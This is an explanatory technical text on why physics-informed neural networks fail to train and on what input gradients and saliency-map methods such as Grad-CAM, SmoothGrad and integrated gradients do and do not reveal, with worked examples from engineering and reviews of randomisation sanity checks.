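Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020), in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, investigated why these networks often give poor answers. They began with a problem whose solution was known, based on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency. After 40,000 training steps, the network fitted the boundary badly. They plotted histograms of the gradients in every layer, separately for the boundary and equation terms of the loss. The boundary gradients clustered tightly around zero, while the equation gradients were much more spread out.

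Wang and colleagues suggested that the equation loss was dominating the boundary loss, and that training was finding a function that obeyed the equation but not the boundary conditions, like the rod at 50 °C. This was not the usual vanishing-gradient problem, in which one would expect the equation loss's gradients to vanish first because that loss involves a longer chain of derivatives.

They analysed a simpler equation, with the solution sin(Cx), to see where the imbalance came from. Their upper limit on the equation gradient grows as C⁴, while the limit on the boundary gradient does not depend on C. Doubling C, which makes the solution oscillate twice as fast, makes the first limit about 16 times larger. An upper limit doesn't prove that the gradients get that large, but the imbalance did grow with C in the networks they trained.

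Their remedy was to multiply the boundary loss by a weight that the program updates during training. The program divides the largest equation derivative by the average boundary derivative, ignoring signs. If these are 5 and 0.05, the new weight is 100, and a running average smooths out sudden jumps. They also designed a new architecture with extra connections that multiply signals together, and tested the two changes separately. The table gives errors for networks with five hidden layers of 50 units, on the Helmholtz problem and on the Klein–Gordon equation, which describes another kind of wave:

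| Method | Helmholtz error | Klein–Gordon error | Klein–Gordon training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.0% | 17.9% | 200 s |
| Re-weighting only | 0.74% | 1.06% | 200 s |
| New architecture only | 1.97% | 1.97% | 760 s |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.28% | 1,040 s |

Re-weighting alone cut the errors by a factor of 17 to 19 without extra training time. Wang and colleagues report a 50- to 100-fold improvement, but that also requires the new architecture. On the Klein–Gordon problem, re-weighting also removed the histograms' sharp spikes at zero. This is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause of the errors, because re-weighting targeted the imbalance seen in the histograms and left the network's architecture unchanged. It was probably not the only cause, since the new architecture alone cut the errors by a factor of 7 to 9.

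A third problem shows the limits of the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues simulated fluid in a square box with a sliding lid, using networks that predicted velocity and pressure. None of the four methods gave a reasonable answer, so re-weighting the gradients was not enough. The team suspected that the networks were slightly violating the rule that the fluid can't be compressed, which might allow more than one solution. They used a fix from fluid mechanics and had the networks predict the stream function instead of velocity, because a velocity calculated from the stream function obeys the rule automatically. All the methods except the original then agreed well with a conventional solver, and the best had an error of 3%.

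### Rival explanations of the same failures

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) used loss landscapes to study similar failures. One of their problems is a wave that travels at speed β without changing shape. The exact solution is simply sin(x − βt), but the network's error approached 100% once β exceeded 10. They plotted the landscape along the two directions in which the loss curves most. It was smooth for β = 1 and became more irregular as β increased.

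They concluded that the network was capable of representing the solution but that training could not find it. To test this, they trained the same network on slow waves first and then gradually raised the speed:

| Wave speed β | Error with ordinary training | Error with gradual training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 75.0% | 0.98% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.02% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.33% |

The result shows that the network was large enough. It is weaker evidence that the irregular landscape caused the problem, since gradual training might help for other reasons, such as starting closer to the answer.

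Krishnapriyan and colleagues also found that changing the weight of the equation loss altered the error but did not solve the problem. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who studied other equations, used a different training method and kept adjusting the weight during training. But it means an engineer can't assume that re-weighting will work on a new problem.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, challenge the landscape explanation. They trained networks on the travelling wave with 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, and all 2,000 random starts failed. Their training method stops when progress becomes too small, and they argue that rounding made it stop too early. When they continued training a failed network with 64-bit arithmetic, the loss started falling again and the error dropped steeply. The loss did not rise first,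 which it would have had to do if a ridge in the landscape had trapped the network.

This is a strong test because it changed only the precision of the arithmetic. However, it can't directly explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found. They also used 32-bit arithmetic, but their training method ran for a fixed number of steps and had no such stopping rule.

Histograms also leave out the direction of the gradients. If a network has two weights and its two loss terms have gradients of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the histograms are identical, but the gradients cancel and training stops. Luo, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) that balancing gradient sizes does not remove this kind of conflict. In their account, the functions that satisfy the equation form a long valley in the loss landscape. Training quickly drops into the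 valley, then has to move along it to reach the function that also fits the boundary, while the two gradients partly oppose each other. For the rod, this means getting from a constant 50 °C to the sloping line. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) instead attributes training problems to the high-order derivatives in the equations, which amplify noise in the gradients early in training.

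Each of these explanations could be right for some problems. An engineer whose network fails can try re-weighting and 64-bit arithmetic first, which are easier to try because they leave the network's structure unchanged.

Noticing the failure is harder. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary physics-informed network reached a loss of about 0.013 on the travelling wave, but its average error was 69%. They could calculate the error only because they chose a problem with a known solution. For a new problem, an engineer would have to compare at least some of the network's answers with measurements or a conventional solver, as Wang and colleagues did for the fluid in the box.

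## What does the gradient of an output with respect to its input measure?

The input gradient of a trained network has one derivative, gᵢ, for each input number. If each input changes by a small amount dᵢ, the output changes by roughly

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

The estimate gets worse for larger changes because the derivatives vary with the input. The input gradient therefore measures *local sensitivity*. People often read more into it, such as how much each input contributed to the output, or what would happen if someone changed the physical thing the input describes.

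### Saliency maps

An image classifier calculates a score for each class, such as "dog", and picks the class with the highest score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated one class's score with respect to every number in the image and displayed the results as a saliency map. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and its brightness in the map is the largest of the three derivatives, ignoring signs. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 has a brightness of 0.05. Backpropagation gives all the derivatives in one pass, so the map takes little time to compute.

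Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels in their maps to lie on the object. They used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although they had trained the network only on class labels. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which trained on object positions. This is decent evidence that sensitive pixels tend to be on or near the object. But the maps show only the size of the gradient, not its sign, so they don't show whether darkening a sensitive pixel in the image would raise or lower the score.

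### Other ways to use the gradient

Researchers have proposed many variations on the saliency map. Five common ones involve different calculations and answer different questions:

| Method | Calculation | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | Roughly how much of the output would disappear if this input were zero? |
| Guided backpropagation | The chain rule, with negative signals set to zero at every max(0, z) | Which pixels raise the score along paths where every signal is positive? |
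| Grad-CAM | max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …), where αₖ is the average derivative of the score with respect to the grid Aₖ | Which regions of the image support this class? |
| SmoothGrad | The average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of the input | How sensitive is the output, on average, near this input? |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along a straight line from x′ to x | How much of the difference between f(x) and f(x′) belongs to this input? |

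*Gradient times input* gives contributions rather than sensitivities. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model of the money that two investments will produce in ten years:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Someone with another dollar to invest should choose the second investment. But if they have already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final sum and the second only $10,000.

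This works because the model is linear. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just a Black Box* that gradient times input is only a first-order estimate of the effect of setting an input to zero. For the 2 m cantilever described earlier, it attributes 12 mm of deflection to length, although the total deflection is only 4 mm.

*Guided backpropagation* comes from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a max(0, z) whenever z is negative. The guided version also blocks it whenever the signal itself is negative, which makes the pictures much sharper. However, the result is no longer a derivative, as Springenberg and colleagues note. Take a network that computes

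y = 2 · max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x)

At x = 1, the derivative is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided backpropagation drops the −3 and gives +2, which has the wrong sign. When the same function is written as −max(0, x), guided backpropagation gives 0. The picture therefore depends on how the network is arranged as well as on the function it computes.

*Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), starts from a late layer of an image network, which contains many small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. The program averages the score's derivatives over each grid to get that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero. With two grids weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a position with values 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1, while a position with values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0.

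Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Grad-CAM, produced clearly different maps for the cat and the dog in a photograph, while guided backpropagation produced nearly identical ones. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, typically 14 by 14 cells. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so the map can show roughly where a hairline crack is but can't trace it. Multiplying the map by a guided backpropagation picture restores the fine detail, but that detail isn't a true gradient.

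In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that many saliency maps look speckled because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. When they moved gradually from one photograph to another that looked identical to a human, the derivatives for a single pixel changed a lot, even though the network classified every image correctly. They therefore added random noise to copies of the image and averaged the gradients. Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

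Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by looking at the maps. They acknowledge that the speckles might be real, because the network may depend on scattered pixels. If so, smoothing hides that dependence.

### Saturation

A feature can matter a great deal to an output that is no longer sensitive to it. Suppose a network gives a warning score for a bearing in a machine, and x is how far the bearing is above its normal temperature, in tens of degrees. The score is

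f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU(z) is the usual name for max(0, z). The score rises from 0 at the normal temperature to 1 at 10 °C above it, then stays at 1. At x = 2, making the bearing slightly hotter or cooler changes nothing, so the gradient is 0. Gradient times input is also 0, and so is SmoothGrad unless the noise is large enough to take x below 1. Yet the score is 1 only because the bearing is hot.

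Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to motivate *integrated gradients*. The method compares the input x with a chosen *baseline* x′:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

With a baseline of 0, the path runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole score.

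Integrated gradients always add up in this way:

IG₁ + IG₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called *completeness*, and it follows from the chain rule. The rate at which f changes along the path is the sum, over all inputs, of the derivative of f with respect to each input times that input's total change. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in f.

Completeness also helps to catch numerical errors, which arise because a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend using more if the error is larger. But a correct total doesn't guarantee a sensible split between the inputs.

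### Choosing a baseline

If the baseline is the normal temperature, the bearing's attribution is 1, the amount by which its score exceeds a normal bearing's. If the baseline is x = 1, which is 10 °C above normal, the attribution is 0 because the score is already 1 there. Both attributions are correct because they compare the bearing's score with the scores at different baselines.

With several inputs, the baseline also changes how they share the credit. A load F at the end of a cantilever of length L produces a bending moment of FL at the wall. For a load of 1.2 kN and a length of 2 m, the moment is 2.4 kN·m. Integrated gradients split it as follows, with all moments in kN·m:

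| Baseline load and length | Moment at baseline | Difference to explain | Load's share | Length's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 kN, 0 m | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 kN, 1 m | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 kN, 2 m | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, length gets nothing because it is the same in both beams, although the moment is certainly sensitive to length.

When inputs interact, a single number for each cannot show the effects of removing them both separately and together, whichever baseline is used. Setting the load to zero removes the whole 2.4 kN·m, as does setting the length to zero or setting both to zero. To match all three results, the two inputs would each need an attribution of 2.4 kN·m, but their attributions would also have to add up to 2.4 kN·m, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied, including gradient times input and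 integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

Integrated gradients also depend on the choice of a straight path from the baseline to the input. For example, a chain whose two links can hold 1 kN and 3 kN can hold only 1 kN. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all of the credit to the weaker link. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over every order, gives each link half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. They prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs only compare methods within a class chosen in advance.

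For finding dark cracks in pale concrete, a baseline of plain concrete makes more sense than a black one. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline for images because a black image contains no objects. But a black pixel in a crack equals that baseline, so xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero and the pixel gets no credit, however much the network depends on it.

Zero can be even worse for physical quantities, since a beam whose material has zero stiffness would bend without limit. The average of the data can also be a poor baseline. If a valve is always fully open or fully closed, the average is a half-open valve that the network has never seen. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises a similar concern about average weather states that never occur, but also notes that having to choose a baseline helps by making the question explicit. Engineers often have a natural choice, such as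 the previous design or normal operating conditions. When they don't, they can average over many baselines, which *FRInGe* (2026) describes as more stable, but they still have to decide which ones to include.

### Accurate outputs with inaccurate slopes

When engineers use a surrogate to improve a design, its gradient must also be accurate for the physical system. As with the beam surrogate, the gradient can have a large error even when the output error is small.

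Suppose a designer wants to minimise x², and a surrogate instead computes

x² + 0.01 sin(100x)

The ripple changes the value by at most 0.01, but its derivative is cos(100x), so it can change the slope by up to 1. If the designer starts at x = 1 and follows the surrogate's slope downhill in small steps, they get stuck at about x = 0.474. The true value there is 0.225, while the best possible value is 0. The surrogate's lowest point is very close to the true optimum, so a search that compared predictions over the whole range would have found a good design.

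More accurate predictions don't necessarily fix this. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, give the example of a ripple of (1/k) sin(kπx). As k increases, the error in the value shrinks towards zero, but the error in the slope still reaches π. They also prove a reassuring result. At the point where the surrogate's slope is zero, the size of the true slope is at most a constant multiple of

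e₀ + e₁ + e₀e₁

where e₀ is the surrogate's output error and e₁ is its derivative error. If both are small, the surrogate can't lead the designer to stop on a steep slope.

Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs, as in SmoothGrad, can suppress a fine ripple. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 reduces the ripple's slope from 1 to about 0.01 and leaves the average slope of x² unchanged. But the averaging would also remove a real physical effect on the same scale.

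In *Geometry-conditioned differentiable surrogate with adjoint Monte Carlo sampling for scintillator detector co-design*, Pepa, Marashli and colleagues (2026) checked the derivatives of a surrogate that predicts how much light reaches a particle detector's sensors, given 13 design dimensions. They changed each dimension slightly in the physical model, reran it, and compared the results with the surrogate's derivatives. They report that gradient descent on the surrogate can effectively optimise the main dimensions. But they caution that being able to differentiate a model doesn't make its derivatives physically correct, and that a smooth learned model may miss small-scale changes in the true response.

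Checking derivatives one at a time can miss an error in their relative sizes. *Differentiable Surrogate for Detector Simulation and Design with Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore also compares the direction of the whole gradient with the direction of the simulator's gradient. That direction determines which design the program tries next.

Engineers can also limit the harm from wrong slopes by returning to the simulator. *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026) describes designing lenses with a surrogate, then testing every final design with a full solver. In one comparison, the surrogate's design spread light slightly more evenly than one optimised with the solver, and took 372 seconds instead of 479. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), the team retrained the surrogate between rounds of design,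 and the designs improved each time. A final check catches a design that doesn't work, but it can't show that wrong slopes led the search away from a better one.

### Training on derivatives

If the simulator can provide derivatives, engineers can train the surrogate to match them. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add the squared error in the derivatives to the usual loss:

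loss = average of (f − m)² + |∇f − ∇m|²

where f is the true function and m is the network. The ripple 0.01 sin(100x) adds only about 0.00005 to the first term but about 0.5 to the second, which is 10,000 times as much. A network with this ripple would therefore have a high loss, and training would tend to remove it.

Czarnecki and colleagues tried this on seven standard test functions, and the error in the predicted *values* on new points fell substantially for six of them. The exception was Ackley's function, which is extremely bumpy. Matching its local slopes made the predictions worse when there were few training points, but improved them when there was enough data.

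Yao and colleagues note that simulators can often calculate derivatives with little extra computation. Storing the derivatives and training on them is harder because their number grows with the square of the number of grid points, so Yao and colleagues compress them first.

The derivatives also have to be accurate. If a simulator's output has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an engineer estimates a slope from two runs whose inputs differ by 0.01, the slope's noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the error from the ripple. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) reports that a surrogate trained on such estimates added nothing over 90 paired runs, partly because the search usually stopped before it had collected enough data to use the surrogate.

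Choosing a better network and training method can also improve derivatives. On a set of physics formulas, *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) reports first derivatives about 1,400 times more accurate than those of networks trained in a standard way.

### Sensitivity, use and cause

Even a perfectly accurate gradient doesn't say what would happen if someone intervened in the world. Return to the bearing that is 20 °C above normal, and suppose that wear causes both the heat and the eventual failure, while the heat itself does no harm. Someone who sees the temperature highlighted in a picture might conclude any of the following:

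| Claim | Is it true of this bearing? | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score is locally sensitive to temperature | No, the derivative is 0 | Change the input slightly and rerun the network |
| The network used the temperature | Yes, it accounts for the whole rise in the score from the normal baseline | Replace the input with the baseline and rerun the network |
| The temperature causes failure | No, wear does | Cool some worn bearings and see whether fewer fail |

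If an engineer pointed a fan at the bearing until it cooled to its normal temperature, the warning score would fall from 1 to 0, but the bearing would be just as likely to fail.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an input has no physical effect because the network ignores it. Making a beam longer causes it to bend more, but the network trained on the catalogue of beams in fixed proportions ignored length. An attribution of zero for length would have been correct for that network, but badly misleading to anyone using it to learn how beams behave.

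*FADO* (2026) draws the same distinction between features that help a model predict and features that would change the outcome if someone changed them. According to *CAS* (2026), a feature can be highly predictive because it is a proxy for a cause, shares a cause with the outcome, or results from the outcome. An engineer estimating a causal effect from records instead of an experiment needs further assumptions, including that no unrecorded factor affects both the feature and the outcome. For the bearings, the records would have to include wear and cover both cooled and uncooled bearings with similar amounts of wear.

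## When does a gradient picture fail to reflect the model?

A sensible-looking saliency map is a poor reason to trust a network if a broken network would have produced the same map. Researchers can check for this by breaking a network on purpose and redrawing the map. With some popular methods, the map hardly changes. Maps from other methods depend on details that have no effect on the network's predictions.

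### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Objects in photographs usually have clear edges, so someone who sees a dog's outline in a map may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the dog by its shape.

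Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer back to the input, and drew a new map at each stage. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned, so a map that stays the same afterwards can't show any of it.

A separate test used a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of those labels right. The network could do this only by memorising the images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A method that shows how images relate to their labels should give different maps for this network and for one trained on the real labels.

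The networks included a classifier of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. To compare maps without relying on their eyes, Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity:

- *Rank correlation* compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest attribution. They calculated it both with and without the signs. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a correlation of 1 without signs and −1 with them.
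- *Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches.
- A *histogram of gradients* records the directions of the edges in each picture, and the measure is the correlation between the two histograms.

Unrelated noise maps score close to zero on all of these. The results of the weight test were:

| Method | Effect of random weights | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
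| Gradient | The map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs change but the object stays visible | Mixed |

One network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation gave almost identical pictures for the trained network and for one with completely random weights, so a doctor who found one picture convincing would have found the other convincing too.

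The label test gave similar results. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of each digit, so they looked plausible even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

The results are mixed because gradient times input is zero wherever the image is black, so a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is random. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiply by the input in the same way. The signs carry most of the information about the network, and when they were kept, rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply in which Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients pass the test if the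 signs are kept. An engineer who uses integrated gradients should therefore draw positive and negative values in different colours.

### How an untrained network can draw a recognisable picture

Even the plain gradient can pick out edges without any training. Take a network that compares each pixel in a row with the next one and adds up the increases:

f(x) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂) + …

For the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, only the difference between the third and fourth pixels is positive. The gradient is 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0 (taking the slope of ReLU at zero to be zero, as most software does). The map marks the edge even though the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for a one-layer *convolutional* network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. In such a network, pixels in a uniform region all have the same derivative, and the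 derivative changes at an edge.

Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves this for a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

A patch of two pixels, one white and one black, written (1, 0), shows why. The filter (2, 1) gives a response of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. If the weights are random, the filter (2, −1) is equally likely, and its response is also 2. Filters such as (−2, 1) have a negative response, which ReLU sets to zero, so they contribute nothing to the calculation.

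Guided backpropagation also drops every filter that has a negative weight in the next layer. If both of the remaining filters have a weight of 1, their sum is

(2, 1) + (2, −1) = (4, 0)

which is the original patch, but brighter. The ordinary gradient keeps negative weights. If the two weights are 1 and −1, the sum is

(2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2)

which looks nothing like the patch. With enough random filters, the guided sum approaches the image, while the ordinary gradient looks like noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours need at most about a thousand copies for an error below 0.1.

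For trained networks, the evidence is an approximate argument and experiments. The trained filters remove some image patches, such as those without edges, so the gradient picture is cleaner than the photograph and seems to pick out the important parts. But this filtering is nearly the same whichever class score one differentiates.

Their most direct evidence comes from a 16-layer image classifier. They kept its trained convolutional layers but randomised the later layers, which combine the detected patterns into class scores. The network could no longer classify images properly, yet the guided picture barely changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the original network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided picture again barely changed, but the ordinary gradient map changed a lot.

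The panda experiment is better evidence against guided backpropagation than for the gradient, because Smilkov and colleagues found that a gradient map can change a lot even when the network's answer stays the same.

### Is the randomisation test fair?

Similar maps can be correct for both the trained and the random network if the image contains only one thing worth highlighting. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this affected the original results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map for the trained network should highlight it. A random network that responds to anything other than background might also produce a map that highlights the digit.

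They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. For one task, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object was on a particular list, in this case the espresso. The network named the correct object in about 77% of new pairs. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs with a random network, but only the espresso with the trained one. The method also passed a test on images of digits with added rectangles or circles, highlighting the shape or the digit depending on which the network had learned to identify.

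These results are compatible with Nie and colleagues' account. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks trained for different tasks, and training can change which patches the filters remove. Nie and colleagues compared class scores within one network. Guided backpropagation might therefore show that a crack detector ignores the sky without helping to explain why it called a mark a crack rather than a stain.

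The test's result can depend on which photographs the engineer chooses. If every photograph shows one crack on plain concrete, a random network's map may highlight the crack too, so photographs that also contain joints, stains and shadows are more informative. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly cautions that a method's failure on one task doesn't show that it is insensitive to the weights in general.

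Binder and colleagues noticed a different problem. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient on the randomisation test, but much better when they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. They looked for reasons why the randomisation test might favour the gradient, and found one in the measure of similarity. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

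where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so the result is close to zero, which counts as an excellent score. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would pass easily. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their good performance may come from the noise.

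They also argue that a faithful map *should* stay partly the same while only the later layers are random. Write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the early layers and g is the later ones. If φ does not respond to a certain pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is. The correct attribution is zero both before and after someone randomises g. Similarly, some networks have skip connections that carry signals past the randomised layer, so even their outputs may change little.

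Strong signals from the early layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the next layer multiplies them all by random weights. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more than the stronger one to a positive total. A map that highlights the same region after the weights are randomised may therefore still be correct.

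This is a good defence of methods whose maps change slowly as the randomisation moves down through the layers. It doesn't explain the X-ray pictures, because Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer of that network. Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change with the model, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They recommend treating the test as a yes-or-no check.

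Researchers still sometimes read too much into the layer-by-layer test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the original version to a new image classifier and finds that the maps change a lot. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But maps of pure noise would also have changed a lot, so the result rules out one kind of failure without showing that the regions are correct.

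### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix these problems with a *smooth* test, which averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps and randomises the network from the input end first. The averaging removes some of the noise that had helped the gradient. Similarity between maps before and after randomisation rose strongly for gradient methods and barely changed for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

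The *efficient* test does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. Instead, it measures how disordered each map is by sorting its values into bins and calculating the entropy

ξ = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of pixels in the first bin, and so on. The score is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

score = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the pixels in the trained network's map fall equally into two bins, the entropy is log 2. If they fall equally into four bins after randomisation, the entropy doubles to log 4, so the score is 1. A map that was already noise can't become much more disordered, so it should get a low score.

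The ranking of methods changed considerably. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the original result. No method was consistently best, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored slightly below an attribution made of random numbers. Every method's attributions changed to some extent when the weights became random, so they all passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

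The new tests are only modestly more reliable than the original. Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test's results stayed stable when the images or weights changed slightly and responded when they changed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test averaged 0.61 over 16 comparisons, the smooth test 0.62 and the efficient test 0.65. The efficient test also relies on a random network producing a more disordered map than a trained one, which it may not do if the photograph contains one obvious object.

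The simplest version of the randomisation test is probably the most useful for an engineer. It compares maps from the trained network with maps from a copy whose weights have all been randomised. Both sets use photographs from the intended use and are viewed side by side with the signs visible. If nobody can tell the sets apart, the maps are no use for checking what this network has learned. If they differ, the method has passed only a minimal test.

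### Adding the same function to every score

A map can depend on the weights and still show something that has no effect on the prediction. The *softmax* function converts an image classifier's class scores, or *logits*, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

Now add the same function g(x) to every logit. Since exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(fᵢ) × exp(g), the factor exp(g) appears in every term above and below the line and cancels. The probabilities are the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes:

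∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

and g can be any differentiable function. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. This matters because the original saliency maps, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad all use logit gradients.

Suppose a crack detector has two inputs, a pixel x₁ on the crack and a pixel x₂ in the background. Adding g(x) = 10x₂ to both logits has the following effects:

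| | Original network | Altered network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit for "crack" | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 10x₂ |
| Logit for "no crack" | −2x₁ | −2x₁ + 10x₂ |
| Gradient of the "crack" logit | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Gradient of the difference between the logits | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Probability of a crack | 1 / (1 + exp(−4x₁)) | 1 / (1 + exp(−4x₁)) |

In the altered network's saliency map, the background pixel is five times as bright as the crack, although it does not affect the network's predicted probability of a crack.

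*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a real image classifier with 19 layers. After the alteration, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the photograph, while those based on the probabilities did not change.

This can be a concern even if nobody has tampered with the network. Classifiers usually train on a loss calculated from the probabilities, which is the same for both crack detectors, so fitting the data doesn't favour either one. Other parts of training, such as weight decay, may still favour a small g, and an ordinary network might contain little of it, but a logit map alone doesn't show how much.

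One remedy is to differentiate the probability, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) suggests, because the probabilities are the outputs people actually want. The paper also tried the logarithm of the probability in Grad-CAM and a related method, and with few exceptions saw no noticeable difference. For a plain gradient or Grad-CAM, this is what the chain rule predicts:

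∇pᵢ = pᵢ × ∇(log pᵢ)

The two gradients differ only by the factor pᵢ, which is the same for every pixel, so the maps match once the program rescales their brightness.

Probabilities have a drawback too. When the crack detector is 99.9% sure, the derivative of the probability is only about a thousandth of the derivative of the difference between the logits. A method that averages probability gradients over many images therefore gives confident predictions very little weight, although the pattern in any single map is unchanged.

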